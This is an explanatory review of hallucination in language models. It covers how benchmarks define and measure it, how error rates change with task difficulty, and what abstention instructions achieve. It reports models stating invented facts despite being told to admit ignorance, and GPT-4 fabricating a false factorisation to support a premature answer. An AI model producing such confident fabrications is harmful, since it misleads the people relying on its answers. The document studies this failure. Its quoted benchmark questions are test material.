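# Hallucination in language models: how it changes with task difficulty, and what instructions against it achieve

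## What counts as a hallucination and what makes a task difficult

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train a neural network on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting billions of numbers (the parameters) until the network assigns a high probability to the word or word fragment that came next. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it answers questions instead of merely extending them. To produce an answer, the program calculates a probability for every fragment in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text, then repeats these steps until it picks a marker for the end.

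No step in that loop consults a list of facts. Whatever the model has retained about the world is stored in its parameters and affects the output only through the probabilities. For the capital of France, nearly all the probability falls on one word. For the birth date of a minor nineteenth-century botanist, the training text makes it very likely that a day, a month and a year come next, but gives little indication of which ones. The program picks a date anyway, and it looks just like a date that thousands of documents confirm. "I don't know" is also a possible continuation, but it shares the probability with all the possible dates.

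Researchers call output a hallucination when it states as fact something, such as a date, that neither the model's training data nor the material in the prompt supports. An anti-fabrication instruction is any text in a prompt that tells the model not to make things up, to answer only if sure, or to admit ignorance. Whether hallucinations become more common as tasks get harder, and whether these instructions help, depends heavily on what one counts as a hallucination.

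### Hallucination, fabrication and calculation error

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the prompt. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2023, and a user asks in 2025 which city last hosted the Summer Olympics. "Tokyo" is wrong, but the training data supports it, so *HalluLens* treats such an answer as a factual error rather than a hallucination.

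This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues draw their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, object that a model may have learned from other sources, so a clash with a Wikipedia article is weak evidence of hallucination. They ask models to cite sources, then check whether each source exists and supports the claim. One answer in their test cited a real paper on a set of quiz questions but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

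A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a specific item, such as a source, a figure, a software package or a completed action. Fan and colleagues give the example of a program that tries to load "torchlite", a package that does not exist.

A calculation error is a wrong result from a faulty step. If a prompt gives a firm's revenue as 240 million and its costs as 187 million, and the model reports a profit of 63 million instead of 53 million, it has subtracted incorrectly but hasn't invented anything. If the user then asks for profit after tax without giving a tax rate, and the model applies "the company's effective rate of 21.4%", that rate is a fabrication, even if the model calculates the tax correctly. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator would reveal the subtraction error but not the invented tax rate.

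In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) distinguish calculation errors from fabrications in mathematics, though they call both hallucinations. They define calculation errors as mistakes that outside information or tools can verify, and fabrications as claims that can't be verified against anything in the world or the prompt. They trained a separate small detector for each type. On synthetic test data, the detectors were better than two general chatbots at spotting calculation errors. The chatbots were better at spotting fabrications, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to the chatbots' size and broader factual knowledge.

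Whether wrong arithmetic belongs under the heading at all is in dispute. Fan and colleagues exclude it: an answer of 3 to 1+1 is, for them, faulty reasoning, a different capability that deserves its own test. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, include it. Their benchmark has 9,448 items in 65 sub-tasks and sorts hallucinations into four kinds:

- knowledge errors, where the parameters hold wrong or outdated information;
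- missing knowledge, where the parameters lack the information;
- reasoning errors, where the model has the facts but combines them wrongly, which covers mistakes in calculation;
- instruction-following errors, where the output breaks an explicit constraint, such as a ban on commas.

For all four, PRISM's "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the score. A failed proof raises the rate, and so does declining a question that has an answer. On programming tasks, half of the marks are for efficiency and readability, so inefficient or hard-to-read code raises it too. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 37.4% on the maths items and 1.54 out of 5 on code, which gives hallucination rates of 62.6% and 69.2%. Its average rate on the other eight reasoning sub-tasks is 14.4%, and including maths and code raises its reasoning-error rate to 24.7%.

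The published rates allow anyone to recompute the totals without the reasoning category:

| Model | Mean of all four kinds | Mean without reasoning errors | Missing knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.90% | 11.97% | 6.35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.29% | 13.32% | 12.80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.85% | 12.92% | 5.57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.15% | 13.04% | 6.24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.36% | 20.98% | 14.04% |

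Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that is poor at competition maths, rises from eighth to third of the 24 models. However, dropping the whole category goes too far, because 1,117 of its 2,995 items ask for summaries, simplifications or extracts from dialogue. The graders of those items count claims that the source text does not support, which are hallucinations by any definition.

The narrow definition also misses some errors. HalluHard covers law, research, medicine and coding. In coding, its judge looks only for installation commands, imports and function calls that refer to things that do not exist, so a program that runs properly but prints the wrong sum passes. A HalluHard rate therefore shows almost nothing about arithmetic errors and cannot sensibly be compared with a PRISM total.

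Some evidence suggests that the two failures call for different remedies. Wu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained further on worked solutions to school maths problems. The further-trained version had a lower error rate on PRISM's maths items (89%, against 95% for the original), but higher rates for missing knowledge (30% against 12%) and knowledge errors (67% against 43%). The comparison covers only one small model and one training set. Instruction-following errors were also higher, at 62% against 35%, so some of the added errors may be answers in the wrong format. A single total would have hidden that maths results were better while factual recall was worse. For numerical work, the narrow definition seems more useful, because a wrong final figure can come from a slip or from an invented input, and an instruction against inventing things addresses only the invented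 input.

### What makes a task difficult

Experiments make tasks harder in several ways, and a model that copes with one may fail at another.

The most studied source of difficulty is how rarely a topic appears in the training data. As a rough proxy for this, Bang and colleagues graded 44,754 Wikipedia pages by how central each is in the site's network of links. They split the pages into ten bands and wrote 500 questions from each. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, tended to decline more often and to answer wrongly more often as the pages grew more obscure. There were exceptions, as GPT-4o seldom declined at any level and Llama 3.1 405B kept a fairly steady error rate on the questions it answered.

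Long chains of steps make a task harder because an early error carries into every later step, but the number of steps alone is a poor guide to difficulty. PRISM has two multi-step sub-tasks that rely on facts in the prompt. In one, the model has to follow links through a list of short statements. In the other, it has to break a question about a passage into smaller ones, for instance to work out which of two attacks in a news report killed more people. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100% on the first and 50.75% on the second.

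A misleading detail in a prompt can lead a model to answer against information it has. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the prompt gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Paris. Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote in its reasoning that the real birthplace was Ulm, alternated between the two cities, and finally answered Paris. Wu and colleagues classify this error as missing knowledge. The answer is false, but it isn't clearly a hallucination by the definition above, because the text in the prompt supports "Paris".

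Sometimes the information a question asks for is missing altogether. PRISM includes a request for the full transcript of a diplomat's remarks at a closed meeting of the UN Security Council, and the correct reply is that the model has no information. Any substantive answer to such a question is wrong, so the model is accurate only if it abstains (says "I don't know", or that the question has no answer). In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues found that models responded differently to missing facts than to rare ones, and were more likely to decline questions about fictitious artworks and papers than about obscure real ones.

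Long documents and long answers both make a task harder. A long document in the prompt contains the support the model needs, but the model has to find the relevant passages among a lot of other text and combine them. A long answer gives the model more chances to make an error. If one claim in twenty lacks support, an answer with forty claims will contain two unsupported claims on average. Long answers therefore need a measure that works claim by claim, such as the unsupported-claim rate, which is the share of checked claims that their cited sources do not support. A model can lower this rate by saying less, so Fan and colleagues sample up to five claims from each response, however long, and Bang and colleagues also score how many supported claims an answer contains, up to 32.

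Real work mixes these conditions. A company valuation may involve forty steps, a page of irrelevant history and a missing tax rate, so a higher error count does not show which of them caused the extra errors.

### How to measure it, and what "more hallucination" can mean

For short questions that do have answers, every reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Four measures follow:

- Accuracy is correct answers as a share of all questions.
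- The wrong-answer share is wrong answers as a share of all questions.
- The guess rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, publishes it under the name "hallucination rate".
- Bang and colleagues use wrong answers as a share of attempted answers, which leaves abstentions out of the denominator.

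The first three are tied together. With N questions, C correct answers and W wrong ones, the wrong-answer share is W/N, which equals (N − C)/N multiplied by W/(N − C). In words:

wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A model takes two tests of 1,000 questions each. On the easy test, it gets 900 right, gets 60 wrong and declines 40. On the hard test, it gets 400 right, gets 360 wrong and declines 240.

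| Measure | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong-answer share | 6% | 36% |
| Guess rate | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong answers among those attempted | 6.25% | 47.4% |
| PRISM's rate (100 minus accuracy) | 10% | 60% |

The wrong-answer share rises sixfold, from 6% (0.10 × 0.60) to 36% (0.60 × 0.60), because the hard test has six times as many questions that the model cannot answer correctly. The model guesses on 60% of such questions in both tests. So a report of "more hallucination on harder tasks" can mean that the model knows less of what the task requires, that it guesses more readily when it does not know, or both. An instruction not to guess acts on the guess rate and adds no knowledge. To bring the wrong-answer share on the hard test down to 6% at the same accuracy, the guess rate would have to fall to 10%, and the model would decline 540 questions instead of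 240.

Models differ widely in how often they guess rather than decline. On the Wikipedia questions of Bang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 52.6% correctly and declined 4.1%, while Llama 3.1 405B answered 31.6% correctly and declined 56.8%. GPT-4o therefore answered about 43% wrongly and the Llama model about 12%, which gives guess rates of about 91% and 17%. GPT-4o gave more correct answers, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the person asking. The guess rate alone isn't enough to decide which is better, because a model that declined every question would have the best possible rate, zero.

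To cut guesses without losing correct answers, a model needs some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. In the invented hard test, the model attempted 760 questions. If an instruction made it decline half of those at random, it would drop 180 wrong answers and 200 right ones, which would leave most users worse off. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If answers the model marks as 90% certain are right about nine times in ten, and those it marks as 20% certain about one time in five, then declining the low-confidence answers removes mostly errors.

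## Hard factual questions with an instruction to abstain

Most question-and-answer benchmarks count only correct answers, so guessing never lowers a model's score. AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, lowers the main score for each wrong answer, and the prompt before every question explicitly permits the model to abstain. The results show how often models still state wrong facts with that permission.

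### The questions and the prompt

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, science, mathematics, engineering, software engineering, the humanities and the social sciences. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. Examples include the county of a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (Faulkner County) and the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton (24.8). The models have no documents, search engine or other tools, so they can use only what they retained from training.

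GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the poor ones. It revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many right answers, to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the question tested knowledge of one source rather than of the subject. Jackson and colleagues also ran the questions on models from many leading developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. A model with 39% accuracy on AA-Omniscience may therefore do much better on the questions people usually ask. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may also suit GPT-5 and related models better than others.

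Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first appeared in 2025, so facts too new for the training data can explain only a few of the errors that 2025 models make.

The prompt includes the topic and an instruction to give only the answer, with no explanation. The model is also told to say clearly if it does not know the answer or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Jackson and colleagues summarise this as an instruction to answer only if confident. However, the prompt does not mention confidence or a threshold, so it is unclear whether a 40% chance of being right counts as knowing the answer.

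### Grading and the index

A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. On the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the reply counts as not attempted.

Some of the grading rules affect what the results mean. If a model says it doesn't know the answer, its reply counts as not attempted even if it goes on to name possible answers. In one example from the grader's instructions, the model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment about fake barns, then suggests two philosophers, one of whom is the right one. A model can therefore guess without penalty as long as it labels the guess as a guess. But the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect where the reference answer is version 1.5.0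 of a software library, so a few of the recorded hallucinations are incomplete answers.

With c correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, and N as the total of all four, the main score is:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / N

The index equals accuracy minus the wrong-answer share, in percentage points. It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means as many wrong answers as correct ones. The guess rate is i / (p + i + a), using the same counts.

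The size of the penalty determines when guessing raises the count on average. If an answer has a probability q of being right and is otherwise wrong, attempting it adds an average of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is positive only when q is above one half. Jackson and colleagues consider deducting half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full one, which would lower the break-even probability to one third. They consider this because a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first round. The prompt does not mention the penalty, so a model cannot work out the break-even point from it.

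### Results in November 2025

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The table shows two of these and two other models that behave very differently. GPT-5 (high) is GPT-5 with intermediate reasoning set to high.

| Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong-answer share | Wrong answers among those attempted |
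|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

The last two columns are calculated from accuracy and the guess rate, without counting partially correct answers as attempts. For GPT-5 (high), the wrong-answer share is 0.61 × 0.81, or 49%. The guess rate for Claude Opus 4.1 comes from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The announcement lists Claude Haiku 4.5's guess rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, and Jackson and colleagues give 26%.

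GPT-5 (high) and Grok 4 knew the answer equally often, but GPT-5 gave about 620 more wrong answers over the 6,000 questions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models, but also by far the fewest correct ones. Together these cover only 38% of the questions, so it must be the model that Jackson and colleagues report as attempting 42%, with partially correct answers making up the difference. Every other model attempted at least 65%.

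When Haiku did answer, however, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5 (high). Declining questions reduced the number of false statements Haiku made but did not make the answers it gave more reliable. Haiku may still have declined selectively, because it may have had so little of the relevant knowledge that it would have gotten nearly all of the declined questions wrong. The experiment cannot show how well Haiku chose which questions to decline, because it did not record what Haiku would have answered.

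Neither size nor general ability predicted the guess rate well. Among models with published parameters, the larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not consistently guess less. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, which do well on Artificial Analysis' general ranking, guessed often enough to score poorly here. Llama 3.1 405B, which is much weaker on most general tests, was among the more reliable models, with a guess rate of 51%.

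That 51% is well above the roughly 17% that the same Llama model recorded on the Wikipedia questions of Bang and colleagues. A model's guess rate can therefore change a great deal from one test to another, though the cause here is unclear because the questions, prompts and grading rules all differ. Jackson and colleagues also warn against applying their division of models into more and less reliable to questions of a different difficulty. Even within AA-Omniscience, the leading model varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

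### What the results reveal about the instruction

Every wrong answer in these runs came after an explicit instruction that admitting ignorance was better. GPT-5 (high) gave nearly 3,000 of them. Some may repeat an error in the training data or omit part of a version number, and would not count as fabrications. But such cases seem very unlikely to explain most of the wrong answers, so it is reasonable to conclude that models kept inventing names, dates and figures despite the instruction.

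Guess rates ranged from 26% to 81% in the table alone, even though the wording of the instruction did not vary. The range must therefore come from differences between the models, probably in how their developers trained them.

Jackson and colleagues describe only runs that included the instruction, so their results do not show how much it helped. Suppose that, without it, GPT-5 (high) would have guessed on 83% of the questions it could not answer correctly and Haiku on 80%. In that case, the instruction had almost no effect on GPT-5 but greatly reduced Haiku's guessing. The results are equally consistent with Haiku guessing on 26% without the instruction, as a result of its training, in which case the instruction had little or no effect on either model.

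Separating them would require putting the same questions to the same models with and without the final sentence of the prompt, keeping everything else constant. The prompt also asks for the answer alone, which leaves a model little room to express doubt and might raise the guess rate even as the next sentence lowers it.

### The revised question set

Scores rose steeply over the following year, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna. The company doesn't mention the prompt in its list of changes, but warns that scores are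 not directly comparable with those of the first version.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score (formerly called the index) of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The lowest guess rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

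If A is Carbon's accuracy as a fraction, its wrong-answer share is 0.11 × (1 − A) and its net score is A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54, so its accuracy is about 59% and its wrong-answer share is just under 5%. Fable's accuracy minus its net score gives a wrong-answer share of 22% of all questions. It failed to answer 32% of questions correctly, so its guess rate is 22/32, or about 69%. Argon's net score was no higher than Fable's 46, so its accuracy was at most about 48%.

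| Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most about 48% | 4% | about 2–4% | at most 46 |

The two Gemini models show that a model can now have a low guess rate without the very low accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5. But the range of guess rates among leading models is at least as wide as before. In the first round, Anthropic's models had the three lowest guess rates. A year later, Anthropic's most accurate model on this test had roughly the same guess rate as Grok 4 did in 2025, though on different questions.

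Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. With the full penalty, Carbon leads by eight points. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues considered, Fable would score about 57 points and Carbon about 56.

The best score rose from 4.8 to 54 despite the new question set. Artificial Analysis compared models on both versions, and most scored lower on version 1.1. It is less clear how far the low guess rates would carry over to other settings. The guess rate now makes up 5% of the company's overall ranking of models, and accuracy another 10%. Developers therefore have an incentive to improve on this test, and they can practise on sample questions that the company publishes. Some of the improvement may be specific to short questions with a prompt of this kind.

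### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

A guess rate shows whether a model answered, but not how certain it claimed to be. The most widely reported figures on stated confidence come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built with nearly 1,000 subject experts. Most of its 2,500 questions require graduate-level knowledge or very specialised facts. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Each model has to set out its reasoning, give an answer and state its confidence in that answer from 0% to 100%.

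Phan and colleagues then calculate a root-mean-square calibration error. The method sorts answers into groups with similar stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. It squares these gaps, averages them with larger groups counting for more, and takes the square root:

calibration error = √[ Σ (n_g / N) × (confidence_g − accuracy_g)² ]

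Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% for 600 answers, of which 10% are correct, and 30% for 400 answers, of which 5% are correct. The gaps are 80 and 25 points, and the calibration error is √(0.6 × 80² + 0.4 × 25²), or about 64. This is higher than the average gap weighted by group size, which is 58, because squaring gives more weight to the larger gap.

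In early 2025 no model came close to that. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89, the same as if it had claimed about 92% confidence in every answer. The calibration errors of the eight models in the main results ranged from 73, for DeepSeek-R1, to 89. Phan and colleagues conclude that models often give wrong answers with high confidence and fail to recognise when a question is beyond them.

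Phan and colleagues selected their questions in a way that exaggerates this failure. They tried each question on several leading models and kept it only if the models got it wrong or, with multiple-choice questions, did no better than random guessing. A perfectly calibrated model might claim 80% confidence on 1,000 candidate questions and answer 800 correctly. The filter would remove those 800, leaving 200 on which the model has 80% confidence and no correct answers, a calibration error of 80 percentage points. Phan and colleagues accept that the low accuracies are partly by design, and the same selection inflates calibration errors for the models used as the filter and for others that make similar mistakes. Selection may also have raised guess rates on AA-Omniscience, by an unknown amount.

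Later models were not used to choose the original questions, and their calibration errors are lower. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, noted a marked drop with those two reasoning models in April 2025. By November 2026, the most accurate entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39. The runner-up had 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 20, the lowest on the list. Scale's May 2026 results for *Humanity's Last Exam* include three well-known models with calibration errors between those of early 2025 models and the runner-up's.

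A lower calibration error does not have to mean that a model has become better at recognising its mistakes. When a model claims high confidence for everything, its error falls automatically as it gets more answers right. The calibration error can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so accuracy plus calibration error gives an upper limit on a model's average confidence:

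| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (early 2025) | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Most accurate entry, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Runner-up, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |

The calibration error fell by 50 points between GPT-4o and the most accurate entry of November 2026, but the upper limit on average confidence stayed above 90%. A model that gave 94% confidence for every answer, right or wrong, would match the later result, so the drop may come entirely from better knowledge. The runner-up's average confidence cannot have been more than about 67%, so it was much less overconfident than GPT-4o, whatever the cause. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration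 error was 20, compared with 51 for Gemini.

Faulty answer keys complicate these figures further. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with high confidence counts as overconfident. Scale Labs removed errors that outside readers had reported in early 2025, and in September 2026 it announced a corrected and continually updated version of the exam, for use once the remaining faults in the questions limit scores. Artificial Analysis now includes HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, in its overall ranking. Models are still prompted for a confidence score, but the ranking uses only accuracy.

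Overconfidence of this kind limits what the instruction in AA-Omniscience can achieve. A model told to indicate when it does not know the answer can follow that instruction exactly and still give a wrong answer, if it assigns that answer 90% confidence. A model might also report high confidence when asked for a number, yet decline to answer when the prompt allows it. Measuring how often that happens would require collecting both responses from the same model on the same questions.

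## Calculations with more and more steps

Short factual questions mostly test whether a model has retained a fact. A long calculation can go wrong even when the prompt supplies every number and the model can do each step on its own, because each step adds another chance of error. Most of these failures are calculation errors, but some experiments show models inventing intermediate steps to support a result, and an instruction against fabrication might affect that behavior.

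### Addition graded by human difficulty

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the open research project BigScience. None of the models was newer than 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

One of the five tasks consisted of 3,142 sums, each adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of carries, which occur when a column adds up to ten or more. They asked people how likely an average person was to fail, and used the answers to convert the number of carries into an expected human failure rate from 0 to 100. On this scale 24427 + 7120 scores 35, 47309068053 + 95464 scores 65, and a 22-digit number plus a 20-digit one scores 99. The other tasks were anagrams,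 questions about cities, science questions and edits to text, each with its own measure of difficulty on the same scale.

Zhou and colleagues gave the models every item in 15 wordings and sorted about 4.2 million replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, though the link between the two was weak for BLOOM on addition. Avoidance mostly did not rise enough to offset the fall in accuracy, so the models gave more wrong answers on harder items.

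Avoidance did fall from one generation of models to the next. It was common in the early GPT-3 models of 2020, much rarer by 2022 and almost absent in GPT-4. Correct answers replaced some of the avoidance, and wrong answers replaced the rest. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the guess rate, under another name, and found that it rose with model size.

These figures probably overstate how much caution the models lost. The "avoidant" category includes any text that does not amount to an answer, and the early models produced a lot of it. Replying to a sum with an unrelated sentence counts as avoidant, but it does not show caution. When the later models avoided a question, they more often said they could not answer. Zhou and colleagues also used ordinary requests and no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message), so their results describe default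 behaviour, not the effect of an instruction.

Models also got easy items wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when asked "3913 + 92 =". People who checked the answers caught errors reliably only in easy additions and in a wider range of anagrams.

The study left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning techniques. Zhou and colleagues later report similar problems in four newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, based on a collection of examples they call anecdotal. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before the final answer.

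More recent tests also show accuracy falling with difficulty, though most of them do not involve arithmetic. In *RELIC* (2025), models had to judge whether a set of grammar rules could produce a string of words. Every model's accuracy fell to near chance as the rules multiplied and the strings grew longer. Tasks that are hard for people still tend to be hard for models, with odd exceptions. More than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit" in the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), while the models missed both words 98% of the time. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test with Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. Models' own difficulty ratings may be no better as a guide.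 In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, these ratings barely tracked the models' success except on the hardest tasks.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right with probability p, regardless of what happened in the other steps. The probability that the first two steps are both right is p × p. A third step multiplies this by p again, and so on, which gives:

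P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, the result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that gets 99% of single steps right will therefore get most hundred-step calculations wrong.

The same formula gives the length H at which the chance of a faultless calculation falls to some level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

H = ln s / ln p

| Chance that one step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
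|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 6,931 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests hide progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a single-step test, but it makes the feasible calculation ten times as long.

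The formula also shows why it is hard to know when to decline. Under the AA-Omniscience scoring rule, a model should attempt a question only if its chance of being correct is above 50%. A model with 99% accuracy per step should therefore attempt a 60-step calculation, where its chance is 55%, and decline an 80-step one, where its chance is 45%. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it should attempt both. A model that misjudges its per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point can therefore make the wrong decision.

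The derivation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. Repairs can help a great deal. If a model notices and fixes a share r of its errors before they affect later steps, and never spoils a correct step in the process, the effective accuracy per step becomes:

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, p′ is 0.999, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. But a model can also do worse than the formula predicts if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

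### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, another whether a US state ever had a senator who had attended a certain college, and the third whether any series of flights from a list of twelve connects two cities. Every number was prime, and the right answer to all the senator and flight questions was no. To support a wrong answer, a model would therefore have to make a specific false claim that the researchers could check, such as a factorisation of a prime.

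Over 95% of replies began with yes or no and gave the explanation afterwards. GPT-4 got 83.4% of the questions wrong and GPT-3.5 about 60%. In one reply, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). Yet when Zhang and colleagues asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when shown them in isolation, and GPT-3.5 rejected 67%.

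The factorisation is fabricated, more likely because "No" was already in the text than because the model lacked knowledge. The most probable continuation of "No, 9677 is not a prime number" is a pair of factors.

The design makes some of these figures hard to interpret. Because the right answer never varied within a set, a model that tended to deny that large numbers are prime would score close to zero on the prime-number set, even if it could tell primes from other numbers fairly well. The follow-up checks have a similar weakness. A prime has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the right answer about each proposed factor was no, and a model that tended to answer no would seem to recognize its errors. The 87% is therefore better evidence that the models contradicted themselves than that they knew the truth.

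Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to each question. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9%, and GPT-3.5's from 60% to 9.4%. The added sentence has the model work through the problem before answering, so it no longer has a premature yes or no to justify, but it doesn't warn against inventing things. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

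The step-by-step prompt did not work reliably. In a 2024 version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues put three items into each question, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. Even with the prompt, both models were wrong on more than half of these questions, often because they again gave an answer before working it out. With Llama 2 70B, an open model, the prompt gave mixed results even on the original questions.

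Sinha and colleagues examined the same tendency over longer sequences, with a task that required no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contained a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The researchers told the models to give the total without written working.

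All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns declined as the conversation went on. Even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made every update correctly fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce the same result, which does not fit a nearly perfect first turn.

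The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length mattered. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models they tested, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still did worse when it contained errors.

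Reasoning models did much better. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models in reasoning mode stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The first is that these models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs scored as good and may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The second is that later turns leave out the reasoning written in earlier ones, and in the traces the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Another test gives the second explanation some support, since removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models. A prompt telling models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning.

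### How much written steps help

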